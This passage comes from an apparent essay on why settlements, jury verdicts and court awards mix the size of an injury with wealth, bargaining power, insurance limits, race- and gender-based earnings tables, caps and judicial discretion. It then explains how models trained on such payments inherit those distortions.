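Litigation funders advance money to people in this position and take repayment from the proceeds. The advances are nonrecourse, so a claimant who recovers nothing owes nothing. Avraham and Sebok (2018), in *An Empirical Investigation of Third Party Consumer Litigation Funding*, studied the records of about 112,000 cases, most of them car accidents, from one of the largest American consumer funders. The funder turned down about half of the cases. The median quoted rate was 3% a month, so a client might expect to owe $1,420 on a $1,000 advance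 after fourteen months. With monthly compounding and interest charged in six-month blocks, she would owe $1,702. The funder accepted less than it was owed in slightly more than half of the cases. After defaults, fees and these reductions, the median cost was about 44% a year.

The 30% rate in the example is therefore realistic for some claimants. We can't assume that all claimants are so impatient, because people who apply to a funder are usually short of cash, and part of what they pay is for owing nothing if they lose. The advances were also small, with a median of $2,250 in cases that the funder valued at a median of $36,000. Still, $2,250 might cover a month or two of rent, which could be enough for a claimant to turn down a poor first offer.

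Ohio's supreme court banned consumer funding in 2003, and its legislature made it legal again in 2008. Jean Xiao used these changes to study how funding affects malpractice claims. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Law and Economics graduate Jean Xiao’s article accepted for publication*, payments were larger and claims took longer to close when funding was available. One would expect this if some claimants without funding had been settling early because they needed cash. The injuries presumably did not become more serious in 2008. But funding may also have changed which claims people brought, so claimants' ability to wait may not explain the whole increase.

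In theory, funding can also make settlements less informative. *The Effect of Third-Party Funding of Plaintiffs on Settlement* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2013) models a claimant who knows how badly she is hurt and a defendant who does not. In the signalling models described earlier, a worse injury leads to a higher demand. With the loan that is best for the claimant and the funder together, claimants at every level of harm make the same demand and all of them settle, so the amounts would not show who was hurt worse. If the repayment were large enough to use up any award, for example, a severely injured claimant would have no more to gain from a trial than a mildly injured one. Typical consumer advances are probably far too small to have this effect, but it could matter for claimants who borrow repeatedly over a long case.

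Lawyers affect the range too. The first claimant would settle for $63,500 instead of $54,400 if a better lawyer raised her chance of winning from 60% to 70%. *Variability in Medical Malpractice Payments* observes that some lawyers are better than others at predicting outcomes and representing their clients. *An Empirical Investigation of Third Party Consumer Litigant Funding*, the published version of the funding study, found that some law firms got better treatment for their clients from the funder. However, *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* (2019) describes a survey in which even lawyers with more than ten years of experience overestimated their chances of achieving their own minimum goal.

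The lawyer's finances also affect the settlement. Landeo and Nikitin (2018) give $97,000 as the average cost of taking a malpractice claim to trial. Lawyers generally advance this money, so an insurer has less reason to raise its offer if it doubts that the lawyer can afford a trial. A lawyer who can afford one may still prefer to settle early. If the insurer offers the first claimant $45,000 and another 40 hours of work would raise the offer to $54,400, a lawyer on a one-third fee would earn about $3,100 more, or $78 an hour. The lawyer could earn more by starting on someone else's case.

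### Policy limits and unpaid verdicts

A claimant who wins at trial may still have to bargain over payment, because the defendant can appeal and may not have enough money or insurance to pay the award. In *Do Defendants Pay What Juries Award*, Hyman, Black and colleagues (2007) compared verdicts with payments, using a Texas insurance database that records both for each claim. They studied 306 malpractice cases closed between 1988 and 2003 in which a jury found for the patient and the patient received at least $25,000 in 1988 dollars. The verdicts came to $482 million including interest, and the patients received $212 million, or 56% less.

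Three quarters of the patients received less than the verdict with interest, a fifth received about the full amount, and the rest received more. The median patient lost only 19%. The total loss was much higher because the largest verdicts lost the most:

| Verdict with interest | Predicted payment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $96,000 | 4% |
| $1 million | $575,000 | 42% |
| $10 million | $3.4 million | 66% |

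Each tenfold increase in the verdict raises the predicted payment only about sixfold. A model trained on payments would rate catastrophic injuries much closer to moderate ones than the juries did.

Smaller studies that Hyman and his co-authors reviewed also found reductions, from 25% in a handful of Ohio cases to 78% for Pennsylvania verdicts above $5 million. Many of those studies relied on surveys or verdict reporters, whereas the Texas insurers had to report what they paid. But the Texas data omit patients who won a verdict and collected less than $25,000, so the true shortfall is probably somewhat larger.

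Insurance policy limits, the most that an insurer has to pay on a claim, explain much more of the shortfall between verdicts and payments than judges or legal caps on damages do. In cases where a single insurer or defendant paid, policy limits explain at least 73% of the shortfall. Caps account for up to 30%. Judges directly reduced or overturned about 5% of the verdicts, which accounts for about 3% of the shortfall. These percentages overlap, since money that a cap removed may also have been above the policy limit. In one extreme case, a doctor faced a judgment of $13.4 million including interest, and the patient settled for the doctor's policy limit of $181,000.

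When a verdict was below the doctor's insurance policy limit, the payment followed the verdict closely, and the size of the policy had no clear effect. Above the limit, a 10% larger verdict came with a payment only about 2.5% larger, while a 10% larger policy came with a payment about 7% larger. For the worst injuries, the payment is therefore better evidence of the doctor's insurance coverage than of the patient's injury.

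Policy limits also affect settlements before trial. Suppose the person who injured the first claimant has a $30,000 policy and no other assets. She can collect at most $30,000, so her expected recovery from a trial is worth 0.6 × $30,000 ÷ 1.05² = $16,300 today. Her minimum falls to $1,300, and the insurer's maximum falls to $31,300. If they split the difference, she receives $16,300 instead of the earlier $54,400 for the same injury. A defendant with no insurance and $30,000 in the bank would have much the same effect.

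In *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* (2015), Silver, Hyman and colleagues examined 12,383 paid claims against Texas doctors, including both settled and tried cases. Only about 3% of the payments exceeded the limit of the doctor's main policy, and 14% matched it exactly. The share of payments at or just below the limit was 38% for policies of up to $250,000 and 4% for policies above $1 million. Doctors paid their own money, beyond deductibles, in only 77 claims over eighteen years.

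A payment at the policy limit gives only a lower bound on the claim's value, like a reading of 150 kilograms on a bathroom scale that goes no higher. Researchers can identify these payments only if the dataset includes the policy limit, which most public settlement records omit.

Payments for injuries to newborns were the most likely to reach the doctor's insurance limit, and 32% were at or just below it. Doctors who faced these claims carried less insurance than other doctors, although the claims were larger. Claimants' lawyers also told Silver and his co-authors that they routinely reject cases in which the doctor has too little insurance. A dataset of payments would therefore understate some of these injuries and omit others.

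### Testing the advantage of repeat players

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter published *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the best-known argument that experienced parties have an advantage in legal disputes. He distinguished repeat players, such as insurers, from "one-shotters". Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* explains that one-shotters rarely deal with the legal system and tend to have few resources. The supermarket's insurer may handle hundreds of falls a year, but the shopper will probably have only one such claim in her life.

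The insurer can learn from each claim and spread the cost of expert advice over all of them. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) gives the example of a manufacturer that expects lawsuits over a particular part. It can pay for research to defend itself and improve its strategy from one case to the next. A repeat player can also get to know judges and court clerks. It can settle a dispute that might create a bad precedent and wait for a better case to fight, which Galanter called playing for rules.

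A reputation for toughness may matter most in ordinary injury claims. Suppose an insurer spends $15,000 fighting a weak claim it could have settled for $5,000. It loses $10,000 on that claim, but if lawyers hear about it and drop ten similar claims, it saves $50,000. The shopper gains nothing from such a reputation because she has no later claims.

The evidence for this theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Early American studies cited in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* found that governments did better in trial courts than businesses, and that businesses did better than individuals. But a company can also raise its win rate by choosing which cases to settle, and win rates don't measure how much it paid in those cases. The effects of experience and money are also hard to separate. *‘To Have and Have Not’*, which combined historical court records with information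 on wealth, found that repeat players tended to be richer. *A Classic at 25*, a critical review of the research for the article's twenty-fifth anniversary, concluded that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation.

Part of the difficulty may be that injury claims often have a repeat player on each side. A doctor may face only one malpractice claim in her career, but her insurer pays for and controls the defence. The patient's lawyer may have handled hundreds of claims. Hyman and colleagues found similar percentage reductions after verdicts against doctors and against hospitals, although hospitals generally have more money and more experience with lawsuits. This similarity is easier to understand if the doctors' insurers did the bargaining.

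Hiring a lawyer does not remove the whole imbalance. A lawyer who negotiates with the same insurer every month may not want to damage that relationship over one client. The insurer also has records of past payments, and often valuation software, while the claimant usually relies on her lawyer's memory. Galanter's argument seems most convincing for people who negotiate alone, such as an injured driver who accepts an adjuster's first offer over the phone. Their settlements rarely appear in court records, so studies of litigation would miss them.

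### When bargaining power raises the payment

Claimants can have bargaining power too, and it can produce large payments for weak claims. If the first claimant had only a 20% chance of winning the same $100,000, with everything else unchanged, the expected judgment would be worth $18,100 today. The settlement range would run from $3,100 to $33,100, and an even split would give $18,100. If the defendant were also a restaurant that would lose $40,000 in business from a public trial, even if it won, the most it would pay would rise to $73,100 and the settlement to $38,100. That is more than the second claimant received for an identical injury and a claim three times as likely to succeed.

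Even a claim with almost no chance of winning can bring in some money if fighting it costs the defendant more than the claimant. A claimant might file a complaint for a few hundred dollars, while the defendant has to spend $8,000 on lawyers and experts to get it dismissed. A defendant that handles only one such claim may reasonably pay $5,000 to be rid of it, an amount that almost entirely reflects legal fees.

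High costs can also raise the payment for a strong claim. In an example from Shavell (2026), a victim would receive $100,000 at trial but would have to spend $45,000 on pretrial work and $60,000 on the trial itself. If he paid for both, he would lose $5,000. But once he has spent the first $45,000, going to trial would net him $40,000, so he can credibly threaten to do it. A trial would cost the injurer $65,000 on top of the damages, so the injurer will pay up to $165,000 to avoid one. If they settle halfway between $40,000 and $165,000, the victim receives $102,500, which is more than the damages.

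The Texas records include 43 malpractice cases in which the patient lost at trial but still collected at least $25,000; the median payment was $137,000. Silver and his co-authors think high-low agreements probably explain such payments. Before the verdict, the two sides agree on a minimum that the defendant will pay even if it wins and a maximum that it will pay however much the jury awards. These agreements can also greatly reduce a large award. The Texas Lawbook reported on a hospital that paid $9 million under a high-low agreement, only 21% of the jury's award. The patient's lawyer still considered it a good result, because of the state's caps on damages and the years an appeal would have taken. A developer who compared either kind of payment with the verdict would find little relation between the two amounts.

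To find out how often weak claims lead to payment, researchers need a judgment of each claim that does not depend on the bargaining. The expert reviews of malpractice files by David Studdert, Michelle Mello and their colleagues, discussed in the previous section, provide one. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006) compared the reviewers' conclusions with the payments. Patients received compensation in 73% of the claims where the reviewers found an injury caused by error, and in 28% of the claims where they found no error. The average payment was about $522,000 in the first group and $313,000 in the second.

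Weak claims can therefore bring money, sometimes a lot, but errors go uncompensated about as often as claims without an error succeed. The reviewers sometimes found it hard to judge whether there had been an error, so a few of the apparent mistakes in payment may be their own. The payments clearly carry information about whether the doctor was at fault. They also depend on the severity of the injury, although Silver and his co-authors note that payments are higher for grave permanent injuries than for deaths.

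However, the information about fault is a problem for a developer who wants to measure harm. A patient who loses the use of a hand suffers the same loss whether the surgeon made a mistake or the operation carried an unavoidable risk. But the patient whose surgeon made a mistake is much more likely to be paid and can bargain from a stronger position. A model that learned from the two payments would treat some of the effect of the surgeon's fault as part of the harm of losing the use of a hand.

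## Reading jury verdicts and court awards

A jury verdict is imperfect evidence of harm because it adds up several amounts that jurors reach in quite different ways, and a judge or a statute may then change the total. It may still be better evidence than a settlement, because jurors do not bargain over the sum they award. If the supermarket shopper had gone to trial and won, the jury would have given her $84,000 whether or not she urgently needed the money.

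### What goes into an award

| Part of the award | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|
| Medical costs | The treatment needed, local prices and how long the victim will live |
| Lost earnings | The victim's wage and remaining working years, and how far the injury limits work |
| Pain and similar losses | The jurors' judgment, usually without a formula |
| Punitive damages | The defendant's conduct |
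| Deductions | The victim's share of the blame, legal limits and the judge's review |

Medical costs follow the injury fairly closely, although the same operation costs more in some hospitals than in others. Lost earnings depend on the injury and the victim's income together. In simplified form, the loss is

L = (W₀ − W₁) × T,

where W₀ is what the victim would have earned in a year without the injury, W₁ is what she can earn now and T is the number of working years she has left. Courts usually also discount future wages to their value today.

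Suppose two 35-year-old men suffer the same hand injury, and each loses 40% of his earning capacity for 30 years. The one who earned $50,000 a year loses $600,000, and the one who earned $150,000 a year loses $1.8 million. The amounts differ only because the men earned different wages.

Awards also leave out the losses of people who have no legal right to recover. According to a review by the Washington Courts, only a spouse or registered domestic partner can recover for a partner's wrongful death in that state. An unmarried partner of twenty years may grieve just as much as a spouse, but the award won't reflect her grief.

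### Projecting a child's lost earnings

An adult's last wage is usually the starting point for W₀. A small child has no wage, so American experts use statistical tables. *Torts and Discrimination* (Avraham, 2015) describes three kinds. Wage tables give average incomes, worklife tables give the number of years a person is likely to work, and mortality tables give life expectancy, which affects future medical costs and sometimes payments for future pain. All three commonly have separate figures for men and women, and the worklife and mortality tables are often also divided by race.

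In *Biased Damages Awards*, Dominioni calculates what this can mean for a two-year-old who will never be able to work. He uses the US Census Bureau's average incomes for 2015 and assumes 35 working years for every child.

| Child | Average yearly income | Lost earnings over 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| White boy | $60,448 | $2,115,680 |
| Black boy | $38,846 | $1,359,610 |
| White girl | $36,275 | $1,269,625 |
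| Black girl | $30,710 | $1,074,850 |

The Black girl's award is about half of the white boy's for the same injury. Worklife tables would widen the gap, since they assign fewer working years to women and Black workers than to white men. A table averaged over everyone, which lawyers call a blended table, would give all four children the same award.

Estimates of lost future wages often use separate tables by gender and race. Engstrom and Rabin (2019), in *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race, Gender*, cite a 2009 survey by the National Association of Forensic Economics, whose members prepare these estimates for trials. When projecting an injured child's wages, 92% of respondents would account for gender and 44% for race. They also cite a *Washington Post* calculation for two 20-year-olds with identical injuries and the same education, in which the white man would recover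 $2.28 million in future wages and the African American woman $1.24 million.

Defenders of the tables argue that they describe unequal pay without causing it, and that courts should estimate lost earnings as accurately as they can. That argument is reasonable if a group average is the best available forecast for a particular child, but sometimes the court has better evidence. In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson*, a 2015 federal case, a boy had suffered lead poisoning and was under four at the time of the trial. The landlord's lawyer argued that the boy would probably never have earned a university degree because he was "Hispanic". According to the opinion on vLex, his father had a bachelor's degree, his mother had a Master of Fine Arts, and both had good jobs. Two of the boy's own experts had also used statistics for Hispanics, as Hare, a defence lawyer, noted in an alert about the ruling. Judge Jack Weinstein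 held, on his own motion, that this use of ethnicity was unconstitutional, and the boy recovered $2 million.

One assumption can greatly change a projection even when nobody mentions race. The Maryland Courts summarize another lead-paint case, in which an expert concluded that lead had lowered the plaintiff's IQ by four points. An economist estimated that the plaintiff, Mr. Liles, would earn $3,456,127 over his lifetime with an associate's degree, a two-year college qualification, and $1,757,320 without one. He took the difference, about $1.7 million, as the loss. If he had assumed that Liles would not have finished the degree even without the lead exposure, the same method would have given a loss of zero for the same four points. A developer who divided the $1.7 million by four would get about $425,000 per IQ point, even though the $1.7 million is the estimated value of a degree.

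### Where it is cheapest to cause an accident

Avraham uses the example of a school bus operator to show how the tables affect companies. The company has some old buses and some inexperienced drivers, and it serves boys' and girls' schools in white and Black neighbourhoods. It can lower its damages bill without preventing any accidents by sending the safest buses and best drivers to the white boys. Its legal department advises the manager that refusing might breach his duty to the company.

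Suppose better brakes cost $1,500 a year per bus and remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that an accident will permanently disable a child. By Dominioni's figures, the brakes reduce the expected payment for lost earnings by about $2,116 a year on a route that carries only white boys, but by $1,075 on a route that carries only Black girls. A company that cared only about money would buy the brakes for the first route and not the second.

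In the published version of the article, Avraham and Yuracko (2017) call this an incentive to "target" people by race and gender. The company can do this without wanting to hurt anyone, by directing its safety spending to the places where accidents are most expensive. Similarly, a firm that can afford to clean up only one of its two factories saves more in damages by choosing the one in a rich neighbourhood over the one in a poor neighbourhood. Because American neighbourhoods are often segregated, a rule based on income can have much the same effect as one based on race.

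The argument that companies have this incentive is stronger than the evidence that they respond to it. Dominioni cites research on pollution, medical malpractice and lead paint that finds racial differences in exposure to harm, but he acknowledges that these differences have other causes too. The opinion in PropertyCasualty360's *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (2022) notes that poor and minority families are more likely to live in older homes with lead paint. That would be true even if courts awarded every poisoned child the same amount. A company's insurance can also weaken the incentive, unless the insurer charges more for routes through richer areas.

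Many economists would nevertheless defend the pattern as efficient. Dominioni summarizes the defence in two steps. First, society loses less output when an accident disables someone who would have earned less. Second, people with lower incomes would pay less for safety, so lower damages lead companies to provide roughly as much safety as the victims would have bought for themselves.

Avraham and Yuracko reply that separate tables are inaccurate and build in the effects of market failures, and that the defence leaves out how much people care about fairness. The point about market failures seems the most damaging. If discrimination keeps a woman's wage below what her work is worth, her wage understates the output society loses when she is hurt, so the defence fails by its own standard. The accuracy objection is strongest for children, because a two-year-old will be working decades from now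 and today's wage gaps may not last that long. Still, Avraham concedes that it is "extremely difficult" to show that targeting is inefficient. A Jotwell review of the article accepts that courts should stop using separate tables, but is more cautious about the claim that they are inefficient.

A developer who wants to measure harm does not have to settle this dispute, because the efficiency defence is about output and willingness to pay. Someone can accept all of it and still believe that losing the ability to work is as bad for the girl as for the boy. But a model trained on the awards would plan bus routes as if that loss were half as bad for her.

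### Where the law forbids separate tables

California was the first state to ban the practice by statute. Its law passed the Assembly 78 to 0 in the final vote and took effect on January 1, 2020. Under the law, damages for lost earnings "shall not be reduced based on race, ethnicity, or gender" (Lazarski, *SB 41*, 2020). New Jersey approved a similar law in January 2022. It also covers gender identity and sexual orientation, and it forbids courts to rely on statistical tables alone unless all parties agree (Justia, *Prohibiting discrimination in calculation of certain damages*, 2023).

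Elsewhere the law is less settled. Weinstein's ruling does not bind other judges. *For What It's Worth* (2017) describes a criminal restitution case on the same issue and an earlier decision by Weinstein against race-based evidence. A bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2025 would ban such calculations in federal courts and have the Labor Department issue guidance for inclusive tables. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2190 (119th) Bill Overview* (2025). A New York bill has also gone to committee, according to LegiPlex's *Protecting Rights in Civil Earnings Determinations (P.R.I.C.E.D) Act*. In Europe, Dominioni finds that French, Italian and English courts do not separate their tables by race, and that separate tables for men and women matter much less than in the United States, though England is a partial exception on this second point.

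These laws create breaks in the data. A 2018 Californian award for an injured girl may differ from a 2022 award because the law changed in between. Settlements should change too, since the two sides bargain based on the likely judgment, but no court checks how an insurer calculates its offer. An Oregon proposal, which the Oregon Commission for Women and Oregon Commission on Black Affairs supported, addressed this by also covering mediators and arbitrators.

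None of the bans stops courts from basing damages on a victim's own wage, so companies will still save money by running their worst buses in poor neighbourhoods.

### Putting a number on pain

Awards for pain do not, in principle, depend on wages, so they should be closer to what a developer wants. But jurors get almost no guidance about the amount. A judge typically tells them to be fair and reasonable, but not what other juries awarded for an injury such as a broken wrist.

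In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein described injury cases to people eligible for jury service. Some participants rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was, some rated how severely it should be punished, and others set punitive damages in dollars. Participants agreed far more in their ratings of outrage and punishment than in the dollar amounts they set.

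The researchers' explanation is that a rating scale has a top and a bottom, whereas dollar awards have no upper limit and the participants had no reference case to start from. Two people can then agree on how injuries compare but use different dollar scales. For three injuries of increasing seriousness, one juror might award $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000, while another awards $500,000, $1 million and $2 million. Both rank the injuries identically and treat each as twice as bad as the one before.

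If v is the seriousness of an injury and c is the juror's personal scale, the award is c × v. If we saw both jurors value all three injuries, we could work out their scales and remove them. But real juries normally decide only one case. If the records contain only the first juror's award for the worst injury and the second juror's award for the mildest, the mildest injury looks two and a half times as bad as the worst. Averaging over many juries helps if generous juries are equally common for every type of injury, but lawyers who can choose where to sue will try to bring their cases before generous juries.

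The experiment concerned punishment, but jurors may agree somewhat more about pain, because they can roughly judge an injury's severity from medical bills. Deliberation probably does not solve the problem. In a later study of more than 500 mock juries, the same researchers found that a jury's dollar award was systematically higher than its median member had wanted before deliberating, and that deliberation made awards even less predictable.

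When people have no scale of their own, they tend to use any number that is available. Psychologists call this anchoring, and in a trial the most obvious anchor is the sum that the claimant's lawyer requests. In real cases worse injuries also lead to larger requests, so a correlation between requests and awards doesn't show that the requests raise the awards. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this by giving judges a car accident case and changing only the request. The judges awarded more when the injured person had asked for more. Other studies have found that even absurdly high requests raise awards. If the shopper's lawyer asked for $300,000 for her pain instead of $100,000, the jury might well award more than $60,000 for the same wrist injury.

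Dominioni suggests that earnings tables can act as anchors too. A judge who has just heard that a boy lost $2.1 million in wages and a girl $1.1 million may set a lower figure for the girl's pain. This is plausible, but inferred from research on anchoring in general. If he is right, a developer could not remove the tables' influence by deleting the earnings part of each award.

### Groups that receive less

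Awards in actual verdicts have differed by the plaintiff's race and sex, though much of the evidence is old. Avraham cites a RAND study of 9,000 civil jury trials in Cook County, Illinois, between 1959 and 1979, in which Black plaintiffs received about three quarters as much as comparable white plaintiffs. He also describes verdicts from the 1960s in which men received 6% more than the average for their type of injury, medical costs and lost wages, while women received 2% less. Husbands received more for injuries to their wives than wives did for injuries to their husbands.

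Experiments on race have had mixed results. In one simulated case, college students awarded more to a white plaintiff, whereas adults eligible for jury service awarded more to a Black one. The results on gender are more consistent. Mock jurors in wrongful-death cases awarded substantially more for men than for women. They wrote that they had considered future raises, inflation and investment returns for a man, but that for a woman in the same position they would "simply pick a number that seemed fair".

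Comparisons of real awards can never rule out that the groups differed in some way the records omit. Road accident cases in Israel allow a closer comparison, because courts there may not use tables based on race or sex and normally start from the victim's actual wage. Researchers examined 236 district court decisions, nearly all from 1988 to 2018, and recorded each victim's wage before the accident and the monthly wage the judge thought the victim would have earned without it. They then compared victims who had earned the same wage before their accidents.

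Judges predicted that Arab victims would earn 2,751 shekels a month less than Ashkenazi Jews, who are Jews of European ancestry. They predicted that Mizrahi Jews, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East, would earn 2,556 shekels less than Ashkenazi Jews, and that women would earn 693 shekels less than men. The median gross income in Israel in 2019 was about 7,500 shekels a month. A Mizrahi victim who lost half of his earning capacity for 20 years would receive about 307,000 shekels less than an Ashkenazi victim with the same loss, before discounting.

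The differences remained when the researchers compared people in similar occupations and when they looked only at victims over 35, whose careers were well under way. They could not rule out other differences between the cases that the judgments did not mention, and they had to infer ethnicity mostly from surnames. The sample is also unusual, because only a small minority of road accident cases reach a decision on the merits. Even so, the study gives developers reason to doubt that giving a model the victim's wage will remove group differences, since the judges in these cases also knew the wage.

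The same courts' awards for medical expenses and non-economic losses did not vary by ethnicity, nationality or gender. That suggests the disparity came from predicting careers, and it makes the non-economic part of these awards better evidence of harm.

### Caps, reductions and schedules

Legislatures can override what a jury decides. According to Engstrom and Rabin, the modern American movement to limit damages began with a 1975 California law, which capped non-economic damages for medical malpractice at $250,000. California has been raising the limit since 2023, and many other states also have caps.

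A cap hides the size of large awards, as an insurance policy limit does. It also reduces some people's awards much more than others'. Suppose a surgeon's error leaves a retiree and an engineer with the same permanent injury. Each needs $100,000 of treatment, a jury values each person's suffering at $1 million, and the engineer also loses $2 million in wages. With a $250,000 cap on damages for suffering, the retiree's award falls by 68%, from $1.1 million to $350,000, and the engineer's falls by 24%, from $3.1 million to $2.35 million. The cap therefore increases the engineer's award from 2.8 times the retiree's to 6.7 times.

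Awards also shrink when the victim was partly to blame. If a jury found the shopper 25% at fault for looking at her phone, she would receive $63,000 of her $84,000. If a $40,000 cap also applied to her $60,000 for pain, the total would depend on whether the court applied the cap or the fault reduction first. If the cap came first, she would get 75% of $64,000, or $48,000. If the fault reduction came first, her pain award would fall to $45,000 and the cap would lower it to $40,000. Adding $18,000 for her financial losses, she would get $58,000. States differ on the order, so two databases could list awards $10,000 apart for identical verdicts.

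A judge who thinks a verdict is excessive can usually offer the claimant a choice between a smaller award and a new trial. American federal judges cannot use this method to raise an award that seems too low. In the Texas malpractice records, judges rarely intervened.

Storing the jury's original figure for each type of loss alongside the final judgment is a simple partial remedy for these problems. The final judgment is a better guide than the original figure to what the defendant owed, but it is usually weaker evidence of how the jurors saw the injury.

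Workers' compensation boards avoid erratic juries by using a schedule. New York's statute assigns 312 weeks of benefits to the loss of an arm, 244 weeks to a hand and 75 to a thumb. Each week is worth two thirds of the worker's usual wage, up to a maximum. A cleaner who earned $600 a week would receive $97,600 for a hand, and an electrician who earned $1,200 would receive $195,200. Both receive the same number of weeks, so a developer who has the schedule can remove the effect of wages and see that legislators valued a hand at a little over three thumbs. But legislators designed the benefits to replace earnings, and the schedule includes nothing for pain.

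The fund for victims of the September 11 attacks combined both approaches. Its payments for grief, described earlier, were the same for every family of a given size, but it also replaced the income each victim would have earned. Its payments for a death ranged from $250,000 to about $7.1 million, after deductions for life insurance and similar benefits. If the electrician killed by the delivery van had died in the attacks, her family would have received $1 million for lost income and $450,000 for grief under the simple calculation used earlier. The family of a colleague with three times her income and personal spending would have received $3 million for lost income and the same $450,000 for grief.

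Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, reduced these differences. His standard calculation ignored income above about $231,000 a year and used men's working-life figures for women too. He later argued that a future fund should pay every family the same amount. A model would learn mainly what the victims earned from the totals, and only how many relatives they left from the grief payments.

### Suffering at the European Court of Human Rights

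The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rarely explains the amounts it awards, beyond saying that it assessed them "on an equitable basis". It keeps internal tables of amounts but has not published them. In other respects, its awards seem to offer what American verdicts lack. When the court finds that a state has violated someone's rights, it can award money for suffering separately from lost earnings and other financial losses. Professional judges decide the amount, and the court publishes its judgments.

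Fikfak (2020), in *Non-pecuniary damages before the European Court of Human Rights*, tested what the awards depend on, using judgments from 2003 to 2015 on the right to life, torture and other ill-treatment, and unlawful detention. She excluded cases that involved more than one Convention article. The victim's characteristics explained between 0 and 5% of the variation in awards. Age and gender made no difference, and being especially vulnerable or having suffered a permanent injury had no significant effect.

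The state's conduct affected awards much more. An act of torture added about €20,000, while inhuman treatment added about €1,900 and a failure to investigate ill-treatment about €4,000. In one case, the court awarded €10,000 to each of 47 prisoners who had complained about conditions in a Greek prison, although some had been there for more than 11 years and others for a few months. The court has since varied some awards according to the time spent in bad conditions.

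Fikfak concludes that the awards are about the state more than the victim. That may be slightly too strong, as she partly recognizes, because the court considers a victim's age, health and injuries when it decides whether treatment was bad enough to count as a violation, and what kind of violation it was. Severe suffering can therefore raise an award by moving the case into a more serious category. Within a category, though, a model can learn very little from the awards about how much a particular person suffered.

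The internal tables seem to help the court resist the anchoring that affects juries. Fikfak found no correlation between the sums victims claimed and the sums they received. In a case discussed by Altwicker-Hámori, Altwicker and Peters (2016), the applicant claimed €400,000 and received €3,000. But the court usually does not award more than the applicant requests, so a very low claim can still limit the award, as it did for an applicant who asked for one euro and received it.

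Altwicker-Hámori and her co-authors studied 929 victims in judgments from 2006 and found that the awards ranked violations in an order few people would use to rank harm. Awards were highest for violations of life and of physical or mental integrity, as one would expect, but violations of physical liberty brought lower awards than unfair or slow court proceedings. Most of the liberty cases concerned procedural failings, such as overlong detention before trial, and some applicants had behaved in ways that may have made them less sympathetic. Many of the cases about proceedings involved a state that had failed to pay money it owed. A model trained only on the category and the amount could learn to rate a slow court as worse than an unlawful detention.

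Awards are also higher against richer states. Altwicker-Hámori and her co-authors compared countries that joined the Council of Europe before 1990 with those that joined later, which generally had lower prices, and treated Turkey separately. With the type of violation held constant, victims in the older member states received about 88% more than those in the newer ones. This figure is e^0.63 − 1, converted from a logarithmic model. Reading the 0.63 directly as a percentage gives the rougher estimate of 63%.

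They defend the difference by saying that the same sum buys more in Bulgaria than in Germany. Fikfak's results suggest that a developer still could not put the awards on a common scale by dividing each one by the local price level. She too found higher awards against older member states, by €5,277 on average for ill-treatment, but the pattern depended on the violation. Average awards for torture rose from about €20,000 in the smallest economies to €40,000 in the largest, while awards for degrading treatment stayed about the same. Suppose two prisoners each receive €3,000 for degrading treatment, and prices are half as high in one prisoner's country. Adjusting for prices would make that prisoner's treatment look twice as bad as the other's. Fikfak measures the size of the whole economy, which is a poor guide to prices because a large country can be cheap and a small one expensive.

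Some of the difference in average awards between countries comes from the kinds of cases they generate. Suppose the court always awards €2,000 for a slow trial and €10,000 for ill-treatment. A country with 80 slow trials and 20 cases of ill-treatment would average €3,600. A country with the opposite mix would average €8,400, although the court applied the same amounts to both. *How Much is a Human Right Worth* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 14,575 judgments to test prediction models, warns against reading averages by country for this reason. Russian cases, for example, often involve many applicants at once and often end in an award of zero.

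The mix of cases cannot easily explain the whole gap, because the gap remained after Altwicker-Hámori and her co-authors controlled for the broad type of violation. But it could explain part of what remains, because their category for life and physical integrity includes both beatings in police custody and poor prison conditions, and richer and poorer states may differ in how often each occurs. Neither study shows how much of the gap reflects wealth and how much reflects such differences.

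Awards of zero need separate treatment. As Pu and colleagues explain, the court may award nothing because the applicant missed the deadline for claiming money, because a national court had already paid compensation, or because the applicant died and no relative continued the case. It may also decide that finding a violation is enough. A prisoner whose lawyer filed the claim a week late can appear in the data with an award of zero, while a cellmate held in the same conditions appears with €10,000.

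## What models trained on outcomes learn

Each award, verdict or settlement reaches a model as a single number that mixes the injury with everything else that moved the payment. In general form,

Y = g(H, W, B, e),

where Y is the recorded amount, H is the value of the harm, W is the victim's wealth and income, B is the bargaining power of the two sides, and e covers the rest, such as the judge, the doctor's insurance and who was at fault. The developer sees Y only if the harm leaves a usable record. If R = 1 stands for that event, supervised learning estimates E[Y | X, R = 1], where X describes the case. Nothing in the training process separates H from the other influences.

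### Two equally bad diseases

Suppose that quarry workers get a lung disease and dentists get a nerve disease, and that both diseases rate 6 on a harm scale from 0 to 10. Suppose also that payments follow a simple rule:

Y = $20,000 × H + 1.5 × W + $30,000 × B.

Here W is the yearly wage, and B is 1 for a claimant who can afford to wait for a better offer and 0 for one who can't.

| | Quarry workers | Dentists |
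|---|---|---|
| Average wage | $35,000 | $175,000 |
| Share who can wait | 20% | 80% |
| Paid for the harm | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Paid because of the wage | $52,500 | $262,500 |
| Paid because of bargaining power | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Average payment | $178,500 | $406,500 |

A model that sees only the name of the disease will predict the last row, and anyone who reads its predictions as harm will rank the lung disease far below the nerve disease. The omitted-variable formula from statistics gives the size of the mistake. The difference that the model finds between two groups is

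true difference + Σ γₖδₖ,

where γₖ is the effect of the missing variable k on payments and δₖ is the difference in that variable's average between the groups. In this case it is 0 + 1.5 × (−$140,000) + $30,000 × (−0.6) = −$228,000. The lung disease would have to be 11.4 points worse to draw level, on a scale that has only 10.

As with the warehouse workers' back injuries, more records would not reduce the error, because the formula for it does not include the number of cases. The error disappears only if the missing variable has no effect on payments or has the same average in both groups.

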